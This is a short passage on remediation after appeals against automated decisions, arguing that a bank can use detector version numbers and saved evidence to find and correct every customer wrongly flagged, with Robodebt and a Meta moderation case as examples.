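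After a successful appeal, the bank also has to look for other people with the same problem. People won appeals over Robodebt debts and over the Colombian cartoon on Meta's platforms, but the rule behind each decision stayed in place. If detector 8.1 misread payments to undertakers, the bank can use the version numbers and saved evidence to find every affected customer. It can then release their payments and correct their files without waiting for them to complain.
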